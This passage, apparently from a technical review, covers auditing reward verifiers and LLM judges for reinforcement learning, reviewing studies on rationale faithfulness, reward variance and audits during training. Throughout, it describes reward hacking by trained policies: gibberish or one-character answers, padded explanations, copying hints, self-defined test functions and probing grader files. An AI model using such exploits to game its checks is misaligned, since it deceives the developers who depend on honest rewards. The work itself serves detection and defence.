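Padding raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.75 in normal use. Changing the rationale alone raises it by 0.30, and changing the response alone raises it by 0.05, so almost all of the effect passes through the rationale. This judge would do well on the editing test, but if the second rationale credits A's clarity and never mentions its length, it conceals what changed the verdict. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives preliminary evidence of a different failure, in which the reasoning is often sound but has no effect because the model has already committed to a decision. In the table, a judge with this failure would show a large effect of the response and almost none of the rationale.

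An auditor with access to the weights can also use activation patching to look for the cause of a score. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) located internal pathways for length and position bias, but they distinguish showing that a component can change a verdict from showing that the judge used it in a particular case.

### Predicting the verdict on altered inputs

Cue tests become less informative as models improve, because a judge that ignores planted labels produces few flips to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make this criticism and propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. For a judge, the auditor would:

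1. Record the judge's verdict and rationale for a pair of responses.
2. Alter the pair, and have a reader predict the new verdict without seeing the rationale.
3. Show the reader the rationale and ask for a second prediction.
4. Run the judge on the altered pair and compare.

The reader can be a person or another model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

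$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If a rationale raises a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

The result depends heavily on which alterations the auditor chooses. For example, the judge discussed above preferred A for its length but cited the handling of the empty list as its reason. If the auditor replaces the code for the empty list with padding, a reader who trusts the rationale will predict a switch to B, but the judge will still choose A. If the auditor shortens A and keeps that code, the reader will predict A, but the judge may choose B. The rationale then makes the reader's predictions worse, and if accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, the NSG is −50%. But in ordinary pairs, where longer responses also tend to be more complete, the same rationale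 would improve the reader's predictions, and the judge would pass.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from tables of data on subjects such as health and employment. The altered question in each pair was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations helped readers predict every model's answers, with an NSG of 11–37%. However, 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models acting as readers made the wrong prediction. Some failures were unavoidable because the models' own answers varied. For Qwen3-32B, the measured NSG was 36%, but even a perfect reader could have reached only 78%.

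The team then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the NSG by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The team reasonably takes this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanations still provided 88–95% of the original benefit. Most of the gain therefore came from information that a model could supply without access to the process being explained, so a positive NSG alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, and an auditor should include this comparison.

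*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit on open-ended prompts, where explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve predictions of unusual behaviour and mistakes. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. In a table, an explanation can point to one of a dozen listed features. Judging an essay or a proof is more like the open-ended setting, so this less favourable result may be the better guide to generative reward models.

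### Does faithfulness matter for a reward?

When only a verifier's score reaches the policy, its rationale has no direct effect on training. The advantage formulas in the first section contain only scores. Two verifiers that agree on every score would therefore train the same policy, even if only one of them explained its scores accurately. A faithful rationale can also accompany a bad reward, as with the judges that openly favoured fake citations.

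Faithfulness matters when people use the rationales to look for errors. Suppose length wrongly decides 10% of a judge's verdicts, and an auditor reads 300 rationales, about 30 of which are for those verdicts. If half of the 30 mention length, the auditor will find about 15 and probably notice the pattern. If the rationales never mention length, reading 3,000 of them won't reveal the problem. A developer might also respond to the stated reasons, for example by adding a rule about edge cases to the rubric, which would change what the judge writes but not its preference for length.

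Rewarding a verifier for better reasons doesn't solve this. A model that grades the rationale has only the text to go on, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that text alone isn't enough to distinguish genuine reasoning from a later justification. Meta-verification has the same limit, because it checks whether a reported flaw is real, not whether it determined the grade. The previous section described policies that improved when their judges were rewarded for reasons, which is evidence that sound reasons are valuable. It may also be evidence that verdicts are more valuable when they depend on those reasons, but no one tested that.

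Some systems also give the critique to the model that wrote the output. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, used the flaws its verifier reported to revise its proofs. For this use, the critique has to be sound, but it doesn't have to explain the score. However, if the critique correctly points out a missing case and the score depends on length, the policy gets less reward for adding the case in one line than for adding a page of repetition. Training on that score would gradually teach the policy to ignore sound critiques.

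## Does an audit before training predict what training will do?

An audit tests a verifier on outputs that exist before training, but reinforcement learning changes the outputs the verifier has to score. Large differences between verifiers have not shown up in standard measurements. Shum and colleagues' two early verifiers were equally good at selecting outputs, and Lai and colleagues' RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate, but in each pair one worked much worse as a training reward. To find a measurement that predicts the result of training, researchers would need to train a policy on each of several verifiers with known flaws, then compare the policies using a true reward.

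### Better classification, worse training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker compared each answer with the key, and a small language model then reviewed the answers that the checker rejected, such as 45° where the key has π/4. The team used one 1.5-billion-parameter model for this review, both in its original form and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of checking answers.

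Fine-tuning made the learned verifier a better classifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true-positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62. The team then used each version to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the complete verifiers' performance on another model's answers before policy training, and the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

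| Verifier | Precision | True-positive rate | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| Rules and original model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% |

The last two verifiers looked almost identical before training. But with the fine-tuned model, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations, while the true reward fell steeply. GPT-4o determined the true reward by grading answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. The test before training used real attempts at the problems, so it gave little information about such answers.

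The same happened in a run on general science questions. The policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, after training with the fine-tuned model, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in the six categories they highlight. When they used it to train a policy, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, so the test correctly predicted how it would behave in training.

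For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the test was less informative. The original version accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols and the fine-tuned version 29.5%, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same policy exploited the fine-tuned version. Only the fine-tuned version's prompt included the question, and Zhao and colleagues had found judges more vulnerable when their prompts included it. Luck may matter too, since a policy can't learn an exploit until it happens to produce one.

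### Accurate scores that are too close together

Even a verifier that ranks every output correctly can be a poor reward if its scores barely differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which for a policy π and a prompt *x* is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the verifier's scores across outputs for the same prompt. Dividing V by 8 doubles this minimum time. The bound doesn't depend on the verifier's accuracy. A verifier that scores correct outputs 0.501 and wrong ones 0.500 is perfectly accurate, but training with it can still be very slow because its scores barely vary.

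The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with five less accurate reward models, and with a copy of ArmoRM whose scores they had squeezed together without changing the order. The policy improved more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

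The negative correlation for accuracy results partly from the design, because the team built the perfectly accurate model to have low variance. Among the other five models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so comparing those models can't separate the two effects. The theorem also assumes training without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and that division should reduce the problem.

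Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a verifier may separate one model's outputs well and give nearly the same score to all of another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. A benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy can't predict this. High variance also didn't guarantee the best training result. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in the score it assigned but not the largest rise in true reward.

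### A task with a computable true reward

In both studies, the true reward came from another model, which itself makes mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A rulebook determines whether an AI agent may use a tool, and the policy has to explain the decision. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. These features combine into 124,416 possible contexts, few enough for a program to check them all.

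A set of features is sufficient if, once their values are fixed, no change to the other features can alter the decision. It is a minimal reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Let *P* be the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and *R* the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation in the study cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its *P* was 3/8 and its *R* was 1, for a reward of 0.55.

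The team then made seven kinds of flawed verifier:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features settle the decision.
- The recall-only verifier uses *R* and leaves out *P*.
- The noisy verifier randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited.
- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
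- The outdated verifier uses a rulebook with one rule missing.
- The LLM judge uses Claude Haiku, instead of a fixed program, to identify the cited features.

### Selection error and signed gap

To audit these verifiers before training, Arunkumar and colleagues generated explanations for 60 contexts. For each context, one explanation cites exactly a minimal reason, one cites half of it, one cites every feature, one only states the decision, one states the wrong decision, and one cites only irrelevant features. The team then computed two numbers. Selection error is the probability that the verifier *V* prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half:

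$$s = P\big(V(a)<V(b)\,\big|\,r^*(a)>r^*(b)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(V(a)=V(b)\,\big|\,r^*(a)>r^*(b)\big).$$

If the true reward could only be 0 or 1, this would equal 1 − AUROC. The signed gap is the average of *V* − *r*\*. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive, meaning that it scores explanations too high on average, and pessimistic if its gap is negative.

Suppose that one minimal reason with three features explains a decision. The sufficiency scores below are invented.

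| Explanation cites | True reward | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| The three decisive features | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| All ten features | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| No features | 0 | 0.5 |

These four explanations form six pairs. The verifier gives the first and third the same score, which counts as half an error, and it wrongly scores the third above the second. The selection error is therefore 1.5/6, or 0.25, and the signed gap is about +0.24.

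In the first audit, on one rulebook, the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same correct decision. The sufficiency verifier had a selection error of 0.208. A second audit used contexts from the rulebooks in the training set and gave errors of 0.453 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.209 for the sufficiency verifier.

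These results depend on which explanations the auditor includes in the audit. Without the explanation that cites all ten features, the selection error in the example would be zero. Arunkumar and colleagues knew that a sufficiency score can't detect padding and included padded explanations. An auditor who hadn't thought of padding could have approved the same verifier.

### What the policies learned

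The team trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier, using groups of eight explanations, and also computed the true reward of every explanation. They tested the trained models on 96 cases from four unseen rulebooks. The starting model scored 0.731. The table uses the second audit. Where a cell has two values, they are from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without a signal | Final true reward |
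|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
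| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier led to clear reward hacking. In the first run, its score on the unseen rulebooks reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of features the policy cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. But the explanations became shorter, so an auditor who checked only their length would have missed the padding. Training with the recall-only verifier had the same effect.

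The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so whole groups got the same score and every advantage was zero in 137 of the 150 steps. The policy learned very little, and its explanations became slightly worse.

At 15% and 30% noise, the policy ended below its starting point and about as low as with the sufficiency verifier, although Arunkumar and colleagues describe noise as diluting the signal. The result was much worse than in Plesner and colleagues' experiments at similar rates, possibly because changing each of ten features with a probability of 15% alters the cited set in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). With an earlier training set-up that didn't limit the size of updates, a run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083.

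The outdated and coarse verifiers mostly gave wrong scores while still ranking outputs correctly, and they did little harm. During training, the outdated verifier gave the two policies trained with it average scores of 0.62 and 0.46, although their true rewards on unseen rulebooks were 0.875 and 0.840.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm either, but that result comes from one run. The judge's task was also easy, because it only had to identify the features that an explanation cited, and a program computed the score. A judge that has to decide whether the reasons are good could make quite different mistakes. The LLM judge's signed gap was negative in the audit but positive on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, when it gave an average of 0.884 against a true reward of 0.731. The sign of the gap can therefore depend on the outputs that the auditor uses.

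### A formula for the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final true reward with the exact verifier (0.871) minus the final true reward with the flawed one. They summarise the results as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where *s* is the selection error from the second audit and *u* is the share of training steps in which the scores in a group differed. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, *s* was 0.209 and *u* was 0.547, which gives a predicted damage of 0.207. The measured damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier the formula predicts 0.07, less than half of the measured 0.158.

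An auditor can measure *s* without a policy. They can estimate *u* from a short pilot run, but the fit used values from the complete runs. If scores become more uniform as training continues, the pilot estimate of *u* will be too high.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one because of the difference between the coefficients. They argue that an optimistic verifier rewards something the policy can do more of, such as citing extra features, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes updates by undervaluing good explanations. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the coefficients.

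The difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers depends on *u*. Refitting the published figures with *s* alone gives coefficients of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers did more damage per step that carried a signal, but they did not do more damage at a given selection error. For example, the verifier with 15% noise and the sufficiency verifier had similar selection errors (0.192 and 0.209) and did about the same damage over the whole run.

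The other reason is that the pessimistic verifiers that clearly did harm were all noisy, while the harmful optimistic ones had systematic flaws. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an error's direction from the effect of its being random or systematic. A verifier that consistently rejected one kind of good explanation might do as much harm as the sufficiency verifier. For instance, one policy trained with Egashira and colleagues' checker, which rejected English answers, learned to answer in Chinese.

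### What held up in a second set of runs

The team fitted the formula after the first runs, so those runs don't test its predictions. They then rewrote the training code for different hardware and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, varying factors such as the model, its starting ability and the numerical precision. The table compares the formula's predictions with the damage in the first of these configurations.

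| Verifier | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 ± 0.029 |
| Outcome-only | 0.389 | 0.033 ± 0.028 |
| Outdated | 0.051 | −0.004 ± 0.028 |
| Coarse | 0.065 | 0.040 ± 0.031 |

The formula predicted about four times the measured damage for the sufficiency verifier and twelve times for the outcome-only verifier. It also predicted that the outcome-only verifier would do the most damage, but that verifier did less than the sufficiency verifier in this configuration.

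The patterns were more reliable. The sufficiency verifier led to more citations and lower true rewards in all ten new comparisons, and the drop in reward exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. It overestimated the true reward in every configuration, by 0.14 to 0.31. The outcome-only verifier again gave most groups identical scores. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger coefficient, 0.565 compared with 0.175, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

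The size of the damage did not replicate. For the sufficiency verifier, it was 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs, against an average of 0.218 in the original ones. Changing the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the length of training didn't explain the gap. The authors conclude that a policy has to reach a certain level of ability before it can exploit the verifier, because giving a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, a better start raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. But the standard errors are 0.039 and 0.031, so the increase could be noise.

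The policies had at most about 4 billion parameters, and all of them explained a rulebook's decisions. The audit gave similar results on 14 real public rulebooks, with a selection error of 0.488 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency verifier. However, the task was so easy that even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier did measurable damage.

The results on the real rulebooks also show that the true reward doesn't always penalise padding, even though a program can compute it exactly. The policy that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest average reward of the six models tested on these rulebooks, 0.779, although the intervals overlap. Many of the rulebooks have few features, so citing nearly all the features lowers precision only slightly.

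The results support using selection error to reject verifiers or to decide which ones need more work, but not to forecast how much true reward a training run will lose.

### Audits of unit tests

Developers can also audit exact checkers before training. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect patch. They also cite Ray (2026), whose *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes fuzzing checkers before training, that is, running them on many unusual inputs to expose bugs.

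These audits show which wrong outputs a checker accepts, but not whether a policy will learn to produce them. The leaky tests described earlier did little harm, probably because each gap could be exploited on only one exercise. An auditor can therefore try each exploit on other tasks to find any that work everywhere, such as ending the program before the tests run.

### The same judge with a different question

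An audit of an LLM judge applies only to the prompt that the auditor used. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this on explanations of why a request was refused. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for refusal. A language model explains that their assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be refused because it owns a home.

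The study used seven sets of rules for computer access and US benefits, so a program could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 language models. One prompt asked for three ratings from 1 to 5: whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The AUROC figures measure how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't.

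| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: true reasons | AUROC: approval | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When asked about true reasons, the judges passed nearly every explanation. Most explanations did name a real reason for the refusal, so many of these ratings were right, but they barely distinguished those explanations from the rest (AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56). Asking about approval instead helped much only when the judge was strong enough to answer the question. GPT-6 Luna did almost as well as the exact program, while Qwen3.8-27B improved only a little.

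Answering the question about approval first also made GPT-6 Luna's quality rating more accurate. When Arunkumar asked the model for one rating per request on a sample of 700 explanations, the quality rating's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

Arunkumar did not train a policy on these ratings, so their effect on training is inferred. But a judge's selection error clearly depends on more than the model. The audit should use the exact prompt planned for training, including the wording, the order of the questions and the information given to the judge. A developer who audits a prompt with three questions and then removes two to save computation will train on unaudited scores.

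Even the question about approval could be a poor reward. An explanation that lists every fact the person could change will pass whenever some change to those facts could reverse the decision, however many of them are irrelevant. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness, and the policy trained on it learned to pad. A policy trained on GPT-6 Luna's approval ratings might therefore learn to list everything, even though the ratings had an AUROC of 0.97 on explanations from models that had never trained on them. An auditor could check for this by adding such lists to the test set and seeing whether the judge rates them above short explanations that name only the facts that have to change.

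## What has to be checked again while training runs?

A verifier that passes an audit before training can still fail later, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including some that were too rare to appear in the audit.

Suppose that 30% of a policy's outputs are correct and score 0.8, 69.9% are ordinary wrong answers that score 0.2, and 0.1% are wrong answers of an unusual kind that score 0.95. A random audit of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing none of the unusual kind, so the verifier would probably look excellent. In a simple model of training, the probability of each output *y* changes according to its score *r*(*y*):

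$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)},$$

where π₀ is the original policy and *k* grows as training continues.

| *k* | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Unusual wrong | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 98.0% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 93.7% | under 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 42.6% | under 0.1% | 57.4% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
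| 60 | 3.6% | under 0.1% | 96.4% | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The verifier's score for any given output stays the same throughout training. Its AUROC collapses while the policy is still improving, because the ordinary mistakes it detects have almost disappeared. Measuring AUROC again at *k* = 10 would give an early warning, but only 2% of outputs are wrong at that point, so an auditor would have to label about 1,000 outputs to find 20 wrong ones.

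Gupta and Joshi cite a real verifier that worked without reference answers and whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A more recent experiment follows a single policy through training, which that comparison doesn't do.

### A fixed verifier and a changing policy

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose changes to how small language models are trained, such as a different optimiser. The true reward is the resulting improvement in the small model, which takes a full training run to measure. They estimate that testing 25,600 proposals this way would cost over $16 million. Instead, they gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments, asked it to predict the improvement from each new proposal, and based the reward on its predictions.

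In one version, those 100 results stayed fixed. In the other, the team stopped at intervals, tested the current proposals with the highest predicted gains, and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. GPT-6 Sol's weights never changed. With fixed results, it ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16 but 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With updated results, its accuracy at step 128 was 61%.

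Each figure was measured on proposals from the policy trained with that version, so the two versions were tested on different proposals. A cleaner comparison tested both on the same proposals, taken from step 96 of the updated run. GPT-6 Sol ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated results and 46% with the original 100 results.

For example, given the original results, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one optimiser change would produce a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the team's normalised scale, but it actually produced a loss of 1.46. In the run without a correction, the change rose from 30% to 79% of the policy's proposals for that family of models by step 64. In the other run, the first round of tests included the change, and its share fell to 8%.

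The repair required testing only about 100 of the about 24,600 proposals the policy made over 96 steps. When the team tested the highest-rated proposals, the final policy's average gain was 17.06 (in thousandths of a bit per byte), compared with 10.84 when it tested random ones. Adding 100 random experiments before training gave 14.76, so new results from the current policy helped only when they covered the proposals that training was about to reinforce.

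Some verifiers, such as Kimi K2's critic, also change during training. An auditor can detect this by rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs after each update. The auditor can also label new outputs to check whether the policy now produces outputs that the verifier can't judge.

### Random audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, detect reward hacking from the training logs alone. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B. It gives the same rewards whether both are correct or only A is, so training produces the same logs in either case. A person who reads the logs and notices that B is empty can tell which case it is, but only by using information that the verifier didn't supply.

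The experiment used a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and a task with 12-digit answers. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one wrong digit before them, so the model could get full reward by copying the hint. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

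Moya and colleagues then audited accepted answers at random, using the full 12-digit key. They used the wrong answers to estimate which change to the policy would make such answers more common, and moved the policy in the opposite direction. When they audited only some of the accepted answers, they gave each error they caught more weight to make up for those they missed.

| Accepted answers audited | Correct after training |
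|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 97.2% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers kept about 97% of the gain from auditing all of them (64.7 of 66.7 points), with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Auditing half did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, so the small differences between the audited runs are probably noise.

The result is encouraging, but each run had only 320 responses. The model also had one obvious exploit, which it was already using often before reinforcement learning began, so almost any sample of accepted answers would contain it. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs would take many more labels in a longer run. Egashira and colleagues' set-up had 128,000 outputs, which would require 16,000 labels if the verifier accepted half of them.

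### Auditing where hacking pays

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better way to use a limited number of checks. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs, and a program could fool the weaker check by defining its own test function. The trusted check was the problem's real test suite. At the start, about 24% of the programs were hacks, meaning they passed the weaker check but failed the real tests.

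An accepted hack has more influence on training when few other responses to the same prompt are accepted. If the cheap check accepts *k* out of *K* responses and gives all the others the same lower reward, the advantage of each accepted response is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

In a group of 16, this is 3.75 if one response is accepted, 0.97 if 8 are, and 0.25 if 15 are. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest accepted responses, until they had checked a third of all accepted programs. An honest failure got 0.5, a normal pass got 3.5, and a hack caught by the audit got −2.5, so both were 3 points from an honest failure.

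| Programs audited | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random programs, one third | 46–56% |
| Random groups, one third | 36–52% |
| Groups with fewest accepted, one third | Near zero |

The ranges cover three runs. The targeted audits used about half as many labels as either kind of random audit, because the number of accepted programs fell as hacking disappeared.

The reward values help explain why random audits failed here. A hack had a one-in-three chance of being caught, so its average reward was about 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52, well above the 0.5 for an honest failure. With these rewards, random audits would have to check more than half of accepted programs to bring the average reward for a hack below 0.5. Moya and colleagues' random audits avoided this problem by giving caught errors extra weight.

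In a second environment based on arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues tested two corrections that also add weight. Both reduced hacking, but the trained models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. Auditing everything gave about the same accuracy as targeted audits, so the loss seems to come from the noise that random selection and large corrections add to the updates.

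Targeted audits didn't always work. Auditing 10% of accepted programs left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while auditing 20% removed it. Treating a caught hack as an ordinary failure also left hacking at 46%, even when the audits covered the groups with the fewest accepted programs.

The method hasn't been tested on learned verifiers, but it should suit them, because groups with few accepted responses usually come from hard prompts, where a false acceptance does the most damage. Li and colleagues' quick check never rejected a correct program, and their trusted check was a reliable test suite. A learned verifier accepts some wrong responses and rejects some correct ones, and a developer may have only experts to correct it.

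### Withholding uncertain updates

A developer can also skip an update when the verifier seems unsure. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a rule with three outcomes. If the verifier's evidence was strong, they applied the update. If it was borderline, they consulted a second verifier and applied the update only if the two agreed. Otherwise they skipped it.

They chose the rule from a list of candidates fixed in advance, using labelled examples to limit the share of harmful updates, meaning those that reward a wrong answer or penalise a correct one. A candidate qualifies if

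$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(h_t-\rho\,b_t)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(3G/\delta)}{2n}}\le 0,$$

where *b* is 1 if the rule allows an update, *h* is 1 if it allows a harmful one, ρ is the highest acceptable share of harmful updates, *G* is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. A rule must also allow enough updates and stay within the budget for the second verifier. If no rule qualifies, training makes no updates.

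On grade-school mathematics with a limit of 8%, the method used 41% of the updates, of which 7.0% were harmful. The trained model's accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 70.5% when the team used every update and 69.8% when it skipped a similar share at random. Consulting the second verifier every time gave 73.5% at a higher cost. These figures are averages over three runs of a 0.8-billion-parameter model, so the method's 0.6-point lead over consulting the second verifier every time is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

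The guarantee can require many labels. With 20 candidate rules, δ = 0.05 and a calibration sample that matched the reported results, it would require about 196,000 labelled updates, because the share of allowed updates that were harmful, 7.0%, is so close to the limit. If only 3% were harmful, it would require about 8,300. The guarantee also covers only the conditions in which the team collected the labels. When they applied it to a different set of word problems, 10.7% of the allowed updates were harmful. Recalibrating on the new problems reduced this to 7.4%.

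Withholding updates can't stop an exploit that makes the verifier confident. In the example at the start of this section, the unusual wrong answers score 0.95, so a rule based on those scores would accept them without a check by the second verifier. High-scoring outputs still need to be audited.

### Signs to watch

The most direct sign of trouble is a growing gap between the verifier's scores and trusted labels on current outputs. Labelling a small random sample of accepted outputs can reveal a widespread problem. If 10% of accepted outputs are hacks, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

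An average gap can also be misleading. If a policy's accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, outputs that an initially calibrated verifier scores 0.5 will now be correct 86% of the time. These underestimates of honest outputs can hide overestimates of hacked ones in the average. The auditor should calculate the gap separately for high-scoring outputs and for different levels of difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A single on-policy ECE, like the one Agnihotri and Kapoor reported, would average over that difference.

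Changes in length, format and vocabulary take very little effort to monitor because no labels are needed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that took over within about 170 steps. Counting words would have caught this. The other five runs did not collapse, so one successful run doesn't establish that a verifier is safe to reuse.

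Such changes can have legitimate causes, since harder problems may need longer solutions. They justify labeling more outputs but don't prove hacking. An auditor can also rephrase current outputs and score them again. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of one policy's gain in reward from a process reward model disappeared after rephrasing, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

During the training described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), developers checked the logs every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time across 147 environments. They looked for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that the policy was getting a minimum reward by giving a constant answer. They also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did, and searched for attempts to read the grader's files. They confirmed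 every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

If all responses to a prompt get the same high score, the policy may have mastered the task or found an exploit that works every time, and a few trusted labels can distinguish the two.

### When the rubric is the problem

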